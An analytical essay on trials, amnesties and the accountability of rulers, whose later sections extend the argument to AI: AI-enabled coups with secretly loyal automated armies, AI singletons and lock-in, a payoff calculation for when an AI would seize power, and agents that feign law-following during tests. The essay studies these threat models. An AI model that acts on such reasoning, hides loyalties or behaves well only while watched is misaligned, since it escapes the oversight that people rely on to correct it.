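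Recent work suggests that trials and amnesties improve different things. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in new democracies. Sikkink, the best-known advocate of the deterrence argument, was one of the study's six researchers. According to Poliscidata's *Prosecutions Improve Physical-Integrity Rights, Amnesties Strengthen Civil Rights*, the study linked prosecutions with fewer abuses such as torture and killing, and amnesties with stronger civil rights. Lopez and Dancy (2026) call their results a paradox because human rights prosecutions are associated with some gains for democracy but not a uniform improvement.

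### Amnesty as the price of leaving

If fear of trial keeps a ruler in office, his opponents can offer him an amnesty. But they may not have the power to keep that promise, and they have less reason to keep it once he has left office.

Chile's junta decreed the amnesty of 1978 for its own side rather than negotiating it. The amnesty covered crimes committed between the coup of September 1973 and March 1978, but not the murder of Orlando Letelier, an exiled politician whom Chilean agents had killed with a car bomb in Washington. The United States was pressing for justice in that case. Chilean judges applied the amnesty for years before they began to find ways around it. In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the amnesty could not cover crimes against humanity.

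South Africa's white government and its opponents negotiated an interim constitution in 1993 that promised amnesty for political crimes. Parliament then required each person seeking amnesty to apply to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, show a political motive and fully disclose their crimes. When victims' families challenged the law in 1996, the Constitutional Court upheld it, accepting that the old rulers might never have agreed to the transition without the promise of amnesty. About 7,000 people applied, most of them without success.

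P. W. Botha, who governed South Africa from 1978 to 1989, did not apply for amnesty and refused to testify before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. A court convicted him of ignoring the commission's summons, but he won his appeal on a technicality. He died in 2006 without being tried for anything his government had done. Prosecutors brought few cases against people who had not received amnesty, and in 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into claims that politicians had obstructed these prosecutions. Prosecutors' inaction has therefore protected South Africa's leading officials more than the amnesty has, since it did not cover people like Botha who never applied.

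El Salvador kept its bargain longer than Argentina or Peru did, but not permanently. President Alfredo Cristiani signed the agreement that ended the civil war in 1992, and an amnesty followed in 1993. The Supreme Court struck down the amnesty in 2016. Six years later a judge ordered Cristiani's arrest over the murder of six Jesuit priests by soldiers in 1989. He denies having known about the killings in advance. Even voters' approval may not secure an amnesty. Uruguayans declined in referendums in 1989 and 2009 to overturn a law protecting soldiers and police, but in 2011 the Inter-American Court ruled that the votes did not make the law valid.

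Victims had good reason to welcome these rulings, but each one makes the next promise less believable. In the worked example, the dictator leaves only if he thinks the guarantee is at least 82% reliable. He also has to consider that future laws could weaken it. *The Difference Law Makes* finds that new democracies with their own laws against genocide and crimes against humanity start prosecutions sooner and complete more of them, partly because these laws help courts overcome amnesties and immunities.

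The damage is limited, because most of these amnesties held for a decade or more. That may be long enough for a ruler of 75 who wants to die at home, but it may not satisfy a general of 45 on his staff, whose consent the ruler may need in order to leave.

### Whether peace needs amnesty

The case for amnesty is strongest during a war. A peace agreement often needs the consent of the people accused of the worst crimes. JURIST's *Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered* (2026) explores this difficulty in an interview with the conflict resolution scholar Johannes Langer. If the accused refuse, more civilians will die, and their claim to be spared is at least as strong as earlier victims' claim to a trial. Bantekas reports in *Peace, Justice or Both?* that those trying to end long African wars have preferred the International Criminal Court's prosecutor to hold back during mediation.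 The court's treaty lets the Security Council suspend a case for twelve months at a time, but that offers little reassurance to a ruler who wants protection from trial for the rest of his life.

An immediate peace secured by sacrificing accountability may not last. *Peace Making, Justice and the ICC* argues that negotiators who make such a deal deny victims the redress that a lasting settlement needs. Discussing proposals to let Gaddafi go into exile, Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) warned against assuming that things necessarily improve once a tyrant has gone. That warning applies equally to removing a tyrant for trial.

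The deeper disagreement is about which potential victims to count. An amnesty protects people who would die if the present war continued, while a trial may protect people a future ruler would otherwise kill. Krcmaric's estimates suggest that both groups exist, but no one has shown which is larger. Mediators can see the people at risk in the present war, so they will probably keep giving them more weight.

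Governments can also reduce the penalty instead of abolishing it. Colombia did this after a war that, according to Just Security, ended in negotiation with each side still holding grievances. Under the 2016 agreement between the government and the FARC rebels, people who confess to grave crimes face up to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison, while those who deny them and are convicted at trial face up to 20 years in prison. In 2021 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor closed his examination of Colombia, leaving the cases to Colombian courts.

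The worked example suggests why this might suit a ruler too. If the penalty after leaving were −5 instead of −20, leaving at a 50% risk of punishment would be worth −1.5, slightly better than fighting, so he would leave. Guilt would still lower his payoff by 3.5, almost as much as the maximum of 4 under the harsher rule. This works only if he believes that no foreign court will later impose the heavier penalty and that he would still face it if he fought and lost.

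## What follows for a ruler or an agent that never loses its advantage

The dictator in the worked example fears a trial only because he might lose. If he were certain of keeping power, fighting would be worth 10 to him whether the penalty for losing were −20 or −2,000, and no threat of a later trial could push him out or restrain him while he ruled. For the same reason, nobody would ever put an agent that never lost its advantage on trial, as the last step of the argument from power concludes. Such an agent could agree to a trial, as Kenyatta did when he flew to The Hague, but it could leave before the sentence. That leaves open whether anyone could have such an advantage, and whether anything other than punishment could restrain an agent that did.

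### How rulers have lost their advantage

Rulers have lost their advantage through death, elections, defeat in war, foreign intervention and the defection of people who had obeyed them, often through several at once. A ruler's or an agent's advantage would be permanent only if none of these five could end it.

Elections cannot remove a ruler who controls the count or whose police will not obey the winner. Term limits are easier to defeat, since a ruler with a compliant legislature can change them. Foreign governments will not invade if they expect the war to do them more harm than they will accept, so a ruler with nuclear weapons can deter them without being stronger than every other state. He is safe from defection only if the people who carry out his orders never refuse, or if he no longer needs people to carry them out. Death will still end a human ruler's power, but he escapes trial if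 he keeps his advantage until then, as Franco did in 1975.

The Kim family of North Korea has come closest to blocking all five. Kim Il-sung led the country from its foundation in 1948, his son succeeded him in 1994, and his grandson Kim Jong-un took over in 2011. Ballots normally list one approved candidate, and nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that the state was committing crimes against humanity and urged the Security Council to refer the country to the International Criminal Court, but the Council has never done so. Yet Kim Jong-un evidently still thought that the people around him could defect, since in 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song-thaek executed for allegedly plotting a coup.

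### Kant's supreme ruler

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Immanuel Kant wrote that everyone in a state, including its head, should protect the rights of the commonwealth and not treat it as his own to use as he pleases. But he thought that nobody could force the head of state to do this. Anyone who could would be the real head of state, and one would then have to ask who could force that person, and so on without end.

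In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) Kant applied this to punishment. He argued that punishing is something a ruler does to a subject, so nobody can punish the ruler. He also argued that a constitution cannot authorize anyone to resist a supreme commander who breaks it, because a person able to limit him would need at least as much power as he has, and would then be supreme himself. Kant did allow the legislature to dismiss the person who runs the government, but not to punish him. After a successful revolution, he thought, a former king who returned to private life should not have to answer for what he had done on the throne. On that view, Argentina should not have prosecuted its retired generals.

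Kant's claim is about what the law can coherently allow, and the argument from power is about who is strong enough to make an arrest, but both assume that somebody is at the top. A state can be organized so that nobody is. In South Korea, legislators could suspend Yoon but not arrest him, investigators could arrest him but not remove him, and the judges who removed him commanded no police. All of these people also answered to someone else. Legislators face voters and judges face impeachment, for example, so Kant's chain of superiors forms a loop instead of continuing endlessly.

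Kant could answer that when these bodies disagree, one has to prevail, and whichever prevails is supreme. Peru in 1992 and Russia in 1993 support this answer, because in both countries the army decided whether the president or parliament prevailed. But a body that wins one dispute may lose the next. The South Korean police who arrested Yoon did not rule the country afterwards. Kant therefore gives a good reason to think that nobody can punish a supreme ruler, but not that every state must have one. If he is right about the first point, people who want to hold their rulers to account have to prevent anyone from becoming supreme.

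### A single power over the whole world

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its territory. The agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than people. A singleton could still be accountable if it were a democratic world republic, because one branch of government could try officials of another, although no outsider could try any of them.

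Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, since it could end arms races that no group of independent states can stop, but his main worry was that it might turn out bad. When one state among many is badly governed, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better-run countries give reformers an example to follow. None of this can happen if there are no other states. A reader of the economist Bryan Caplan's blog on Econlib (2005) similarly asked what the subjects of a world government would have to compare it with.

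Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because people have organized themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states. That trend is weak evidence, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, mostly because empires broke up.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, finds the weak point of dictatorship in the succession. After Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, their successors kept the party's monopoly on power but gave up the worst of the terror. Caplan feared that technology which prolonged leaders' lives, or let them test their heirs' loyalty, could prevent this softening. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he explains that later generations tend to be milder because a stable regime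 attracts cautious opportunists, who come to outnumber the fanatics who founded it. He thinks hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, because they did not have to fight for it. King Juan Carlos of Spain, Franco's chosen successor, roughly fits this account, since he helped to end the dictatorship he inherited, but the Kims of North Korea do not.

A milder successor helps the living, but he rarely brings the previous ruler to account. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death.

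In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could solve the problem of succession. A computer can store an exact description of a regime's goals in many places, and error-correcting codes can repair any copy that decays. If officials worry that their AI systems have drifted from those goals, they can restart an old copy and compare its decisions. AI workers do not grow old or stop believing in the regime's goals. They concluded that an institution with most of the world's economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. In *What is lock in*, a collection of definitions, Riedel describes values as locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. The argument shows at most that such a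 regime is technically possible.

### A ruler whose forces cannot defect

A dictator who wanted to hold power permanently would first have to deal with the people he depends on. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let him replace them. Davidson explained the reasoning in episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), starting with how coups work today.

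Davidson relied on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Each soldier obeys the government because he expects the others to, even if all of them hate it. Plotters therefore have to change these expectations, which is why they seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers start to join them because they expect others to do the same. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough, provided the rest do not know how many of their comrades oppose the coup.

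The same logic makes a ruler vulnerable, because his soldiers can change their minds together. He also needs civilians to run the country. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so many people had stopped cooperating.

With sufficiently capable AI, the ruler could do without many of these people. He would no longer need an ideology that his officials could believe in, and if he denied his opponents access to equally good systems, he could also outmanoeuvre them. Armed robots would matter most. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program them to follow the commander-in-chief. He adds that it could be enough for a tenth of an automated army to be secretly loyal to one person if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the plotter does not have to be a head of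 state. The paper describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have privileged access to an unreleased AI system and gradually begin to use it for their own purposes.

Unlike the South Korean special forces, robots would have carried out Yoon's order to drag legislators out of the chamber, unless someone had designed them to refuse.

But an automated army would have weaknesses. People would still have to make its chips and repair its robots, at least at first, and they could go on strike or sabotage the army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could use an automated army and police to suppress uprisings and cement his power, but it also notes that a cyberattack can give attackers control of the forces they hack. An attacker could therefore take over an automated army overnight, which would be hard to do with a human one. The AI systems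 might also have aims that their ruler does not know about, in which case he would no longer be the stronger party.

### An AI system as the stronger party

A human ruler with a perfectly loyal army still dies, and his heirs may quarrel. An AI system could run as many copies, none of which would age. It would not need voters. The copies would have less reason than generals do to betray one another, although copies with different experiences might come to disagree.

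Prison would do little to punish an AI system, but a court could order someone to shut the system down, delete it or take away its money. Such a threat can restrain the system only if it cares about what it would lose and someone can carry out the order. Developers can still pause or withdraw their systems.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a restraint that does not depend on punishment. They compare the relationship between people and a capable AI system with different aims to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if they left each other alone, but each does better by disabling the other first, whatever the other does. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Both sides could then profit from trade, and would lose those profits if they attacked.

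Suppose an AI system gains 1 a year from trading with people and values each year's gain at 95% of the previous year's. Trading forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. The system would rather trade than seize everything now for 15, but it would seize everything if that were worth 30. A permanent advantage makes seizure more profitable, because nobody can retaliate. As AI systems improve, they may also gain less from human work, which would make trade less valuable.

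Trade is therefore a better restraint while the two sides are closely matched. But it may also help AI systems gain the advantage sooner, because those that own property can accumulate it. Once they have the advantage, the courts could neither jail them nor make them honour a contract.

### Whether an advantage can be permanent

A ruler only has to keep his advantage until he dies to stay out of court. If he has a 1% chance of losing it each year, he has a 67% chance of keeping it for 40 years, which is probably the rest of his life. An agent that does not die would have to keep its advantage indefinitely. At the same 1% annual risk, its chance of keeping it is 37% for a century and about 0.004% for a thousand years. To have a realistic chance of never losing it, the agent would need the annual risk to keep shrinking towards zero.

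Even people who take lock-in seriously do not all agree that this will happen. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could fix the shape of society for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

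Rulers can also destroy their own advantage. According to the theory in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression protects a dictator for a while but makes losing power more dangerous for him. He then chooses subordinates for loyalty more than competence, and nobody can stop his worst decisions. The paper's examples include Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. AI advisers might remove the trade-off, since they could be both loyal and competent, but a dictator would still have to listen to them.

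Public opinion is a less reliable check on dictators than the economist Ludwig von Mises believed. He thought they had to follow it or face a revolution. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replies that Mises greatly overestimated how much the threat of revolution disciplines dictators. That threat would be even weaker if soldiers could not refuse to fire on crowds.

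These doubts make a permanent advantage unlikely, but if a regime lasted 300 years, most of its victims would die before it fell, and any trial would come too late for them.

### Limits set in advance

Other people can limit an agent before it becomes stronger than they are. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself. The limits also have to work when nobody is left to enforce them. A constitutional ban on a third term is useless if nobody can make the president leave, but an army designed to refuse illegal orders might still do so after the courts had lost their power.

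*Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents, especially those in government, to refuse illegal orders. The paper argues that making people liable for what their AI agents do is a weak safeguard in government, because immunity often protects governments and their agents from being held to account afterwards. In one of its scenarios, a government unit of AI agents called Cyber SEAL Team Six hacks a candidate's self-driving campaign bus, steers it off a bridge and makes the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. Human commandos would have a duty to disobey such an order, and some might also fear prison. Agents that are loyal but not law-following, which the paper calls "AI henchmen", would have neither reason to refuse.

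O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which can act and have duties but do not necessarily have rights. Salib and Goldstein, however, think that rights would give AI systems a reason to cooperate. O'Keefe and his colleagues also discuss the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what courts may do to him. A bad man with a permanent advantage has no reason to obey, but an agent that accepts the law as a reason in itself, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought many people do, would still have one.

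Developers have started to write similar limits into their own documents. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, rewritten in January 2026, bars Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. Its reasoning is close to Davidson's. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, so Claude should think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse. But Anthropic can change the document at any time, and no outside body enforces it. O'Keefe and his colleagues, writing about earlier versions of such documents, said it was unclear how well AI systems follow the law.

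There are several objections to law-following AI:

- A ruler can change the law. In Venezuela, the president gradually filled the courts and the legislature with loyalists. AI agents that obeyed every valid statute would have obeyed his. O'Keefe and his colleagues would rely on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which are harder to change but not impossible.
- Human laws may not suit AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale, and that concepts such as criminal intent are hard to apply to AI.
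- An agent may only pretend to obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts that the law could recognize such agents, but doubts that developers can make them obey it durably. They might appear to obey during tests and stop once supervision weakens.

The last objection is the most serious for an agent that may gain a permanent advantage. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want to verify that agents obey the law before giving them government power. That is the right time to check, but testers can only observe an agent while someone can still punish it or switch it off, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave once no one could. Researchers would need to understand why it obeys, which is much harder than counting how often it does. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*,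 cautiously call law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" technology.

### Divided control and good motives

The reply to Kant suggests another safeguard, which is to prevent anyone from gaining the advantage. A legislature, a court and a president could each control part of an automated army, so that none could use it alone. But if all three used the same AI model, one hidden flaw or secret loyalty could affect every part, so they would need models from different companies.

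Dividing power between countries may become harder if economic growth accelerates. Suppose a country's output is 1/n, where n falls by one each year, and a rival follows the same path one year behind, with output 1/(n + 1). When n is 10, the leader's economy is 10% larger than its rival's, and when n is 1, it is twice as large. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the ratio would not change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. However, growth can't accelerate forever, and the leader would have to act before growth slowed and its rivals caught up.

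The remaining safeguard is an agent that does not want to abuse its power. Most people refrain from murder for reasons other than fear of the police, and Bostrom's friendly superintelligence would behave well for similar reasons. The United States is a partial example. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer its rivals. Its restraint was only partly moral, since it had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, and American presidents had to face voters.

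Nobody can design a human ruler's motives, and the struggle for power tends to favour people who want it badly. Developers try to shape an AI system's motives but cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded. If they have failed, they can correct the mistake as long as people can still stop the system.
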